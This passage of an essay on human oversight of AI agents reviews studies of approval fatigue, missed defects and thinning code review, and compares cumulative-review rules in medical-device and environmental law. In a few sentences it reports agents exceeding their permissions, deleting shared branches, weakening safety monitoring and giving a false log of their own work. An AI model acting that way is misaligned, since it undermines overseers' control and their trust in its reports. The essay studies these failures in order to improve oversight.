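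Still, many developers seem to have changed how they oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who restrict an agent before it starts, for instance by ruling out certain code libraries, and who draft plans with it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 50.5 per cent of software practitioners reported setting limits in advance. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose, because it turns the user into the agent's maintainer.

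How much protection this gives depends on the limits. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without an approval request. Many of these rules were far broader than they looked. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets an agent do almost anything, though it appears to permit only one tool. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off altogether.

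### When the work looks finished

Watching the whole task helps only if people can tell when it has gone wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew Python, each of whom did six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and in the other two had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

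They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Programming skill helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

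A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds up, occasional errors may not keep overseers alert, because a good agent produces long runs of correct work.

Feedback may help more. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first half of the study and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had actually performed. Some of that gain could come from practice.

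Better displays have been disappointing so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

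When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach was reasonable. Their idea of a correct answer also shifted as the agent worked. An overseer's standards might shift in a similar way over ten approvals on the autonomy ladder.

### Approving the plan

An overseer can approve a plan before the agent starts, instead of checking each action or watching the work. People seem to check plans more closely. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. But users may reject a plan without having found a fault in it, because they wanted a different approach or changed their mind after seeing the plan written out.

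*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports less encouraging results from an experiment in which 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct its actions one by one, some could do both and some neither. The assistant's plans for three of the six tasks were faulty.

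Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each faulty plan, depending on the task and the group. The range for good plans was 81 to 97 per cent, so people trusted faulty plans almost as often as good ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, since one faulty plan still led to the right result in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs.

Editing helped where a plan had a clear fault. In one task the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step and the assistant carried out only one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it did. In an alarm-setting task where the plan was already correct, letting people edit it reduced correct results from about 92 to 78 per cent. Checking actions one by one helped in a task about a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the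 assistant often picked the wrong itinerary. It raised correct results from 6 to 23 per cent when people couldn't edit the plan.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and no real money was at stake. A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the more recent coding studies give little reason to think people would be better at spotting the ones that remain.

People can also set standing rules, which are closer to the plans that Quinn and Bratman had in mind. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action by hand. In the second group, an AI model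 let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people with standing rules stopped the smallest share of excessive actions, 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for those who approved everything by hand and 54 per cent for those with the AI model. This was because 114 of their 140 rules only required the assistant to ask. When it asked about an excessive action, they said yes 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that approved everything by hand. They may have felt that the rule had already protected them, but the experiment can't show that.

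An excessive action isn't always unwelcome. In the group that approved everything by hand, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan's categories were also broad, so a firm "never" could block something useful. For private information, every action in the simulation was excessive, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose it there, but they couldn't have known what was coming. Yan concludes that permission is partly a "commitment-design problem". In the terms of the earlier sections, most of these people had a rule but no plan to stop.

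An agent can also take an ordinary instruction as permission to do more than the user meant. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in a couple of cases its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

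### Twice the output, thinner review

Those experiments last about an hour, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in accepted code changes. Ten months later the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise.

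Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It would be unfair to call this laziness, because people were giving about as much written feedback as before, but it had to cover far more code. This is a little like the case of the ten firms, since a developer who submits more changes gets the credit for them and uses up reviewing time that everyone shares.

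For an incrementalist, the flat rate of reversals is good news, because the company delegated a lot of work quickly and quality didn't collapse. But a reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change, so the rate misses defects that nobody has found. He and colleagues also point out that it misses code that works but is hard to maintain. The rate also doesn't show whether the staff could still take the work back. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limits on spending for the tools, so other companies may fare differently.

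Review has become thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Changes with traceable AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for those changes and to 46 per cent for the rest. The rate fell for both, so reviewers weren't commenting less only on changes labelled as involving AI, though some of the other changes probably involved AI that left no trace.

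### Conversations that people rate highly

The largest study outside programming is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A conversation has *disempowerment potential* if it could lead to any of these.

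The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Severe cases in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer still. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seem to have sent the assistant's words unchanged.

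Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Rewards like this could lead the advisor in Oberman's model to cultivate reliance. The higher ratings also mean that satisfaction at the time is weak evidence of endorsement. Some people who sent messages the assistant drafted later regretted it and felt that the words weren't really theirs.

Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand or did afterwards. A person who asks for a script may never use it, or may use it and be happy with the result. Their definition is narrower than the one used for the ladder. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values, so an office whose staff forgot how to do its purchasing might not qualify. They also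 analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect a loss that built up over a hundred of them.

### Telling the views apart

The incrementalist's argument depends on people noticing errors. In the earlier example, a trial was worth running only if it exposed at least 37.5 per cent of the bad delegations. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, far below that threshold, and the programmers fixed 39 per cent of silent defects, just above it. The comparison is rough, because a real trial also gives errors time to surface, but it suggests that approving actions one at a time isn't enough by itself to support the argument.

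People often reject plans, which lends some support to the case for using them, but they also trust faulty ones often enough to weaken that case. Yan's results raise a different problem because most of the participants didn't set firm limits. The results don't show that people break such limits.

The rise in automatic approval is consistent with almost every view on this question. Users may have learned that the agent is reliable, grown used to checking less, or preferred each small step while disliking where the steps lead. None of these studies had people compare their present arrangement with the one they had before delegating anything, so the studies don't show how common looping preferences are.

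Researchers who did ask would need to follow the same people for a year or more. They could recruit several dozen offices that were gradually giving an agent more authority over purchasing. At the start and end of the study, the overseers would compare every pair of arrangements, first unaided and then with a full account of the costs. They would also have a real chance to return to an earlier arrangement.

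If overseers' preferences are circular, fully informed overseers would still approve each small step but reject all the steps taken together. If the problem is uncounted costs, they would reject some of the steps once they saw those costs. If the overseers themselves changed along the way, they would reject the final arrangement at the start and accept it at the end. If competition was driving them, they would want every office to hold back but refuse to hold back alone.

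The researchers could also show half the offices, chosen at random, a comparison with the original arrangement before each approval. If those offices stopped delegating sooner, that would be good evidence that people delegate more when they judge each step only against the last one. The researchers could also plant harmless faults to see whether people were still checking, and have staff do the purchasing by hand for a week to see whether they still could.

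Outside researchers have begun to get some of the access they need. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Records like these could show how permissions grow if they covered a longer period, but not what the same people would choose if offered the old arrangement back.

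## How reviews of whole series have worked in medicine and environmental law

For decades, regulators of medical devices and land use have faced changes that look minor one at a time but turn out to be serious together. They have tried several ways of reviewing such changes as a whole.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Most regulated medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. It doesn't have to show that the new device is safe and effective. The predicate may have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before the current system began in 1976. This is very close to stepwise approval, because at each clearance the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds only that the new device is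 no less safe and effective than its predicate.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one such chain back from the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant that the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 different devices. Two months after the clearance, Australia's registry of joint replacements reported that many patients with the implant needed another operation. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent needed one within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

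The accumulation of small differences was only part of the trouble. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the ASR XL also had a new combination of three features that each had a precedent, and the manufacturer had compared them with different predicates.

The ASR XL also shouldn't have gone through 510(k) clearance. It belonged to the highest-risk class of devices, for which Congress had intended a stricter process called premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Congress let such devices use 510(k) clearance temporarily, but at the end of 2012 the FDA still hadn't finished moving them off it. The stricter requirement took effect for metal-on-metal total hip implants in May 2016, and none is now approved for sale in the United States, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. The case is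 therefore better evidence against using stepwise clearance for high-risk devices than against using it for all devices.

A stricter review might also have missed the problem. Redberg pointed out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval doesn't always involve randomized trials. Manufacturers later examined more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips and found that the parts had worn more than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted.

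Even a short chain of approvals can end somewhere surprising. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes one with only two steps. In 2005 the FDA cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders as equivalent to a 1995 system that tests for illicit drugs. In 2008 it cleared a test that identifies where a cancer started as equivalent to the autoimmune software. All three products compare a patient's sample with a database.

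### How often clearance goes wrong

Most cleared devices, unlike the ASR XL, have not had a serious recall. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 per cent of them had been recalled in one of the two more serious classes. The study has no comparison group of devices that went through a full review, so it can't show how many of those recalls a different process would have prevented.

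It does show which clearances were riskier. Devices that cited a predicate with three or more ongoing recalls were about 9 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Devices that cited more predicates also had somewhat more recalls. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer, perhaps because there had been more time to find the older predicate's faults.

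*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at the most serious recalls, which indicate a high probability of severe harm or death. Devices based on a predicate with such a recall were 6.4 times as likely as those in a matched comparison group to have one themselves. Some kinds of device may be inherently dangerous, which would explain part of this pattern even if new devices didn't inherit faults from their predicates. But the rules let a manufacturer cite a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

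Researchers have had to reconstruct the chains by hand. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes back through 771 links using individual clearance summaries, some of which didn't name the predicate. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest a quicker check, based on the codes the FDA uses to group similar devices. A new code in a device's ancestry may mean that a new technology or use has entered the chain. The ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot contains 50 devices with 15 different codes, one of them for operating tables. These changes of code don't show that the robot is unsafe, but a reviewer can use them to decide which links to examine.

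### A baseline that stays put, for a while

The FDA's 2017 guidance on changes to existing devices recommends that a manufacturer changing its own device compare each new version with the most recently cleared version, not with the version just before. The manufacturer should apply for a new clearance when "the cumulative effect of individual changes" meets the FDA's threshold.

Suppose a manufacturer makes four changes that each add 3 points of risk, and an increase of more than 10 points requires a new clearance. None of the changes would require one if each were compared with the version just before it, but the fourth would if compared with the last cleared version, because the total increase would then be 12 points.

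After the new clearance, though, the count restarts from zero. The overseer who made a fresh plan at levels 3, 6 and 9 of the autonomy ladder had the same problem and still reached level 10. The rule also relies on the manufacturer to keep the count, even though the manufacturer must spend time and money on a new application.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Software that uses AI may need frequent updates, and a new application for each one would be slow. To avoid this, the FDA proposed *predetermined change control plans* in 2019, and Congress authorized them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under such a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

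FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- A description of each planned change, specific enough to test.
- A protocol for making the changes, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each update has to pass, and how users will hear about it.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

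A plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain its software on new data from the same kind of patients, or to make it work with another brand of scanner. The plan can't change the device's intended use. The FDA also thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would stay safe if the manufacturer changed the conditions or patients it was for. A plan can include automatic updates, but the agency suggests setting boundaries on them.

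Significant changes outside the plan and most changes to the plan itself will probably need a new application. Breaking the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Under the update plan, the new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, and the manufacturer had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. The fixed accuracy targets matter more over a long series of updates. If each version only had to come within 2 points of the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by 10 points, whereas a fixed target limits the total loss however many updates there are.

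The law also provides some protection against long clearance chains for devices with these plans. If another manufacturer cites such a device as a predicate, it has to compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This protection lasts only until the FDA clears a later application that includes the changes. In that review, the agency wants a summary of the changes but doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate.

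Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025 had one, or 5.4 per cent, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, so the two studies probably counted differently. Only 72 per cent of the plans in the first study had public summaries covering all the elements the researchers looked for, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a manufacturer is keeping to its plan. The first plan dates from 2023, so it is too early to say whether devices with plans fail less often.

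### Counting everyone's effects together

A device plan covers one manufacturer's changes to one product, whereas US environmental law tried to cover the combined effects of everyone's actions. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before going ahead. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations under the act that required agencies to consider *cumulative impacts*. These were the effects of an action added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. Under the regulations, such impacts could come from actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant".

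An agency that wanted to approve a small timber sale had to consider earlier logging in the same valley, including logging on private land. It also couldn't avoid a full study by breaking one action into small parts.

Agencies often didn't review cumulative impacts well. McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative Impacts in Environmental Assessments*, examined 89 of the shorter studies that agencies use to decide whether a full one is necessary, and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts. Those studies date from 1992, and practice may have improved later, partly because agencies kept getting sued. But Smith (2006), in *Cumulative Impact Assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act*, found that agencies lost most of the cumulative-impact cases that one federal appeals court decided between 1995 and 2004.

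The baseline was also a weak point. Guidance from the Council in 2005 let agencies treat past actions as part of the current state of the environment, without examining each one. This is reasonable if nobody can reconstruct a century of logging, but it also makes it easy for an agency to compare a new project with a valley that is already badly damaged and find that the project changes little.

An agency could study a project perfectly, find that it would push the total damage far too high, publish the finding, and still approve the project. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

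The Council repealed its definition of cumulative impacts in 2020, under Donald Trump, and restored it in 2022, under Joe Biden. In 2025, after an order from Trump, it withdrew all its regulations under the act. The Council told agencies that the act never uses the term "cumulative effects" and requires them to study reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not those effects would be called cumulative. Agencies can therefore still add up the effects of many projects, but the national rule requiring this is no longer in force.

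The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency that approved the railway had written a study of more than 3,600 pages, but opponents argued that the agency should have examined more closely the extra drilling and refining the railway would make possible. The Court held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of those separate projects, and that judges should generally defer to an agency's decision about how far its study should extend.

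Supporters of these changes have a serious argument. The Council calculated that full studies finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. A duty to consider everyone's actions has no obvious end, so any opponent can name one more project that the agency left out. It is unclear how much of the delay came from considering cumulative effects, but a review with no limit on its scope is bound to be slow and easy to challenge.

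### The bogs that nobody assessed

European law had a similar problem with projects too small to require an assessment. A 1985 directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. For many kinds of project, governments could set thresholds to decide which ones needed an assessment. Ireland based its thresholds on size alone, setting them at 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for planting new forests and 100 for land reclamation.

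The European Commission took Ireland to court, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), known as Commission v Ireland, describes what happened under these thresholds. Ireland had at least 49 peat-producing companies, and machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive, yet no peat project had ever had an assessment. At Clonfinane Bog, which the government planned to protect, extraction began in 1994 on an area below the threshold. By the time somebody asked in 1996 whether the extraction needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares.

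In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare known for its plants and archaeology, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites. They averaged just over 4 hectares, far below the threshold of 100. Ireland replied that the total of about 250 hectares was insignificant, at less than 1 per cent of an area of 30,000 hectares. It also argued that the Commission hadn't shown that anyone had abused the thresholds.

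The court ruled against Ireland on both points. It held that the Burren projects, considered together, were likely to have significant effects. The Commission didn't need to prove abuse or wait for damage, because the rule itself was defective. A government that sets a size threshold must also make sure people can't defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects. A threshold based on size alone is also inadequate, since a small project can do great harm in a sensitive place.

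This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Ireland's rule on forests counted neighbouring areas together, but only those that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. Several developers could each plant up to 70 hectares side by side without an assessment, just as the ten competing firms could each delegate without any of them being responsible for the total. A single developer could also wait three years between plantings, and the count would restart at zero.

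The court later applied similar reasoning to deliberately divided projects. In 2004 it ruled against Spain for treating about 13 kilometres of a much longer railway line as a separate project.

The same judgment shows a gap in the rule. The Commission also complained about intensive sheep farming, which had spread to some 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland and was seriously damaging the land. Ireland answered that it would be absurd to make a farmer seek consent before adding more sheep. The court accepted that the growth in sheep farming might harm the environment, but found that the Commission hadn't shown it was a "project" under the directive. Without a project, the directive didn't require an assessment, however large the total became.

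Enforcement was slow as well. The Commission sent Ireland its first formal letter in 1989, ten years before the judgment, and drained bogs don't recover. The European Court of Justice can also fine a government that ignores a ruling. In *European Commission v Ireland* (2019), the Commission asked for penalties over a wind farm built without a prior assessment. The court ordered Ireland to pay €5 million, plus €15,000 a day until it complied.

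### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Baseline | Who adds up the total | What triggers a review | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance of a new device | One or more devices already on sale | Nobody, as a rule | A manufacturer wants to sell a new device | The FDA refuses clearance, and the manufacturer must find another route |
| Changes to a cleared device | The last cleared version | The manufacturer | The total change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer applies again |
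| Change control plan | The authorized device and the tests in the plan | The manufacturer | A significant change outside the plan | The manufacturer applies again or risks seizure |
| US environmental review under the 1978 regulations | The present environment, including past damage | The federal agency | A federal agency proposes to act or give approval | The agency does a full study but may still go ahead |
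| EU rule against splitting | The environment before the projects | National authorities | The projects together are likely to have significant effects | Authorities assess them before consent but may still approve |

Change control plans have the firmest limits of the five because they cover very little. The FDA can judge the whole range of changes in advance because one manufacturer controls the product and the changes are few and specific. The environmental rules cover the actions of many people who may never have met, and can require only that somebody look at the total effect.

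In three of the five schemes, the party that wants the change either adds up the changes or chooses the comparison. Under the US environmental rules, federal agencies also often reviewed projects that they wanted to build or approve. By contrast, the registries that exposed the ASR XL recorded every type of hip implant and had no product to defend, so they could compare its results with those of other implants.

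### Where AI delegation differs

Hectares and repeat operations are easy to count, and people who disagree about other things can still agree on the totals. Control has no comparable unit, even though an organisation can count the permissions it has given an AI system, because ten trivial permissions may matter less than one that lets the system change its own instructions.

Reviewers of medical devices and land use also keep their skills no matter how many approvals they give. An FDA official who clears one hip implant is no worse at judging the next. But an overseer who hands purchasing over to an AI system may lose the knowledge needed to review the next delegation, and may be relying on the same system for advice about it.

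A medical device also has an intended use, which gives regulators a natural boundary for a plan, but a general-purpose agent has no single use. Permission to send email covers both confirming an appointment and negotiating a contract, so an organisation can rely on the agent for much more important work without anyone approving anything new. This growth resembles the case of the Irish sheep more than that of the peat works. The supplier can also replace the underlying model with a more capable one without any permission changing.

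AI delegation is often easier to reverse. Surgeons have to operate to remove a failed implant, and a bog can take thousands of years to form, but an organisation can often withdraw an agent's permission in seconds, at least while its staff can still do the work. Years of study before each approval would make little sense for a delegation that can be withdrawn so quickly.

These schemes also address only some of the ways a series of approvals can lead to a rejected result. They were designed to catch harms that nobody counts and harms that many people cause together, and they rely on the assumption that a large enough total is bad however it is reached. If an overseer's preferences run in a circle, as they do on the autonomy ladder, even an accurate total won't show where to stop.

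## What an oversight scheme would have to commit to

Keeping a running total of costs would protect an overseer who overlooks small ones. It would not protect an overseer whose preferences are circular, one who changes along the way, or one that is among ten competing firms. An organisation still at level 0 can't know which of these problems it will have, so it would need to commit to a safeguard against each.

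### Four commitments and their costs

The overseer can guard against looping preferences by fixing a stopping range before the first approval and requiring every proposal to beat both the starting point and the current arrangement. On the autonomy ladder, levels 1 to 3 pass this test. Level 4 fails because it loses to level 0, so staff gain nothing by resubmitting it. The same test would have stopped the three directors at T instead of letting them vote their way from S to V. They would have moved to T, which a majority prefers to S, but rejected U, because two of the three prefer S to U.

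The overseer has to refuse a step they would like to take and defend the refusal. They also have to keep using the original starting point for the comparison, however often they make a new plan. The test protects only whoever makes the comparison. The first vote on the three departments' checking hours would still pass, because it left two of the departments better off than at the start.

Checking that the outcome is better than the starting point is a weak test when some losses go uncounted. In the example where the total loss at level n was n² points, level 9 is still 9 points better than level 0, although level 5 is 25 points better than level 0. The overseer needs to keep a running total of the losses and set a limit on it. A limit of 30 points allows level 5, where the total is 25, and rules out level 6, where it is 36. The limit doesn't have to be very accurate. Any limit from 9 to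 63 points would stop the increase somewhere between levels 3 and 7, and the organisation would keep at least 21 of the 25 points it could gain at level 5. This margin for error disappears if a single step causes most of the loss.

Somebody has to keep the total of these losses, including ones that seemed too small to mention at the time. A yearly drill in which staff do the purchasing by hand for a week can reveal some losses that person missed, but it slows purchasing that week and reveals nothing about work it doesn't cover.

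If the overseer is likely to change, the limit must be one that their dealings with the system can't move, like the outside cap in Oberman's model. The overseer could write down at level 0 which levels they would accept, and a reviewer who has never worked with the system could have a veto. The reviewer needs the full history of approvals, or they will be in the position of the amnesiac self-torturer.

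Permissions could also expire unless someone renews them, but the result depends on how many expire at once. The ladder's original overseer will renew the latest permission if it alone expires at level 10, but will let all ten lapse if they expire together. An overseer whose target keeps moving would renew all ten, so someone else has to decide whether to renew them.

If permissions expire after a year, an organisation with 200 of them would have about four renewals a week, and people who renew that often may check no more carefully than the testers who let dangerous commands through. Fresh reviewers know less about the work and may reject something that experienced staff have rightly come to value. Such reviewers may also become hard to find once most offices use similar systems.

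When the harm comes from many approvers, someone outside has to enforce a common rule. Each of the ten competing firms gained 2 points by delegating, so a charge of slightly more than 2 points would stop them all. A rule that covers only some of them is less stable. If eight firms hold back and two delegate, the two get 3 − 2 = 1 point each and the eight get −2 each. That is much better for the eight than the −7 they would get if all ten delegated, but any one of them could get 0 by leaving the agreement and delegating. The rule therefore needs a penalty for leaving. It will also sometimes block a delegation that would have harmed nobody, because an outsider knows less about a firm's work than the firm does. The rule doesn't settle what happens if the firms persuade its enforcer to relax it.

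### The scheme on the ladder

An organisation could adopt four commitments together: every level must beat level 0, recorded losses may not exceed 30 points, a reviewer who still has the preferences of level 0 may veto any level they don't prefer to level 0, and an outside body charges firms for delegations that harm other firms. The table considers each cause of trouble separately, assuming the others are absent. In the last row, each level a firm climbs brings it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the ten firms.

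| What drives the climb | Level reached without the scheme | Rule that acts | First level refused | Where the climb ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer likes each small step but dislikes gaps of four levels or more | 10 | Comparison with level 0 | 4 | 3 |
| The overseer rounds small losses to zero | 10 | Limit on the running total | 6 | 5 |
| The overseer always wants to be two levels higher | 10 | Fresh reviewer's veto | 4 | 3 |
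| Ten firms harm one another | 10 | Outside charge | 1 | 0 |

The reviewer vetoes level 4 because their target is level 2, and levels 0 and 4 are equally far from it.

An organisation that doesn't know its weakness will stop at whichever limit comes first. If it stops at level 3 when its only problem was rounding, it keeps 21 points instead of 25. Losing four points seems reasonable in exchange for protection against ending at level 10, though the loss would be larger if most of the benefits came late in the series.

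Requiring a delegation to beat the starting point can also lead to the worse choice. Suppose nine of ten firms have already delegated their contract negotiations and the last is considering it. The last firm scores −9 points if it refuses and −7 if it delegates. Both are below the 0 it started with, so an overseer applying this rule would refuse and leave the firm at −9. The comparison is useful only if refusing can preserve the starting point, and here the other firms' delegations have already ruled that out.

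The table omits expiry dates because the ladder has no way back down, so if a permission lapsed, the organisation would have no earlier arrangement to return to. For expiry dates to work, an organisation has to keep the old arrangement usable from the first approval on, which means paying for trained staff and up-to-date supplier records that it may never need.

### When to reopen the plan

Every one of these limits will look wrong to somebody eventually, and sometimes they will be right.

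If the overseer may revise a limit whenever they now prefer to, the ladder effectively has no limit, because an overseer at level 3 always prefers level 4. This freedom does suit an overseer whose judgement has improved, and a believer in time-slice rationality would see no reason to require more than a present preference.

Quinn's principle points to a stricter rule, which allows revisions only in response to facts that the plan didn't foresee. This rule can be too strict, because an overseer who set the limit at level 1 out of dislike for AI may later realise that they were being unfair without having learned any new facts. With AI, the rule is more likely to be too loose, because unforeseen facts, such as a better model or a rival's launch, turn up nearly every month, and a team that wants level 4 can always cite one.

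Asking two more questions would rule out many of these excuses: would the overseer have set a different limit if they had known the fact at the start, and did the organisation itself cause that fact, for instance by letting its staff forget how to do the purchasing?

Even good tests let bad revisions through if people ask often enough. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests to loosen a limit are justified, and the reviewer judges 80 per cent of requests correctly, whether justified or not. The reviewer will grant 8 of the justified requests and 18 of the 90 unjustified ones, so more than two thirds of the revisions will be mistakes. Allowing only one request a year wouldn't change that share, but it would greatly reduce the number of mistakes.

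A waiting period helps in some cases. It would help the worker on her coffee break, because her wish for a second episode passes, but not the ladder's overseer, who will still prefer level 4 in six months.

Revisions to a limit can also add up. If each new version only has to improve on the previous one, an organisation can delegate more and more to AI by revising its plan, without ever breaking it. Whoever approves a revision should compare it with the first version as well as the previous one.

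### Eight revisions of a safety policy

AI companies' safety policies are the closest thing to a public test of whether such commitments hold. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. When explaining a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined the early levels of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely blank.

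Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes look reasonable individually. The first version called for tests every three months. Anthropic disclosed that it had once finished three days late, and the 2024 version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards.

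Other revisions made the policy stricter. The 2024 version added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A change in April 2026 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The largest change came in February 2026, when, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

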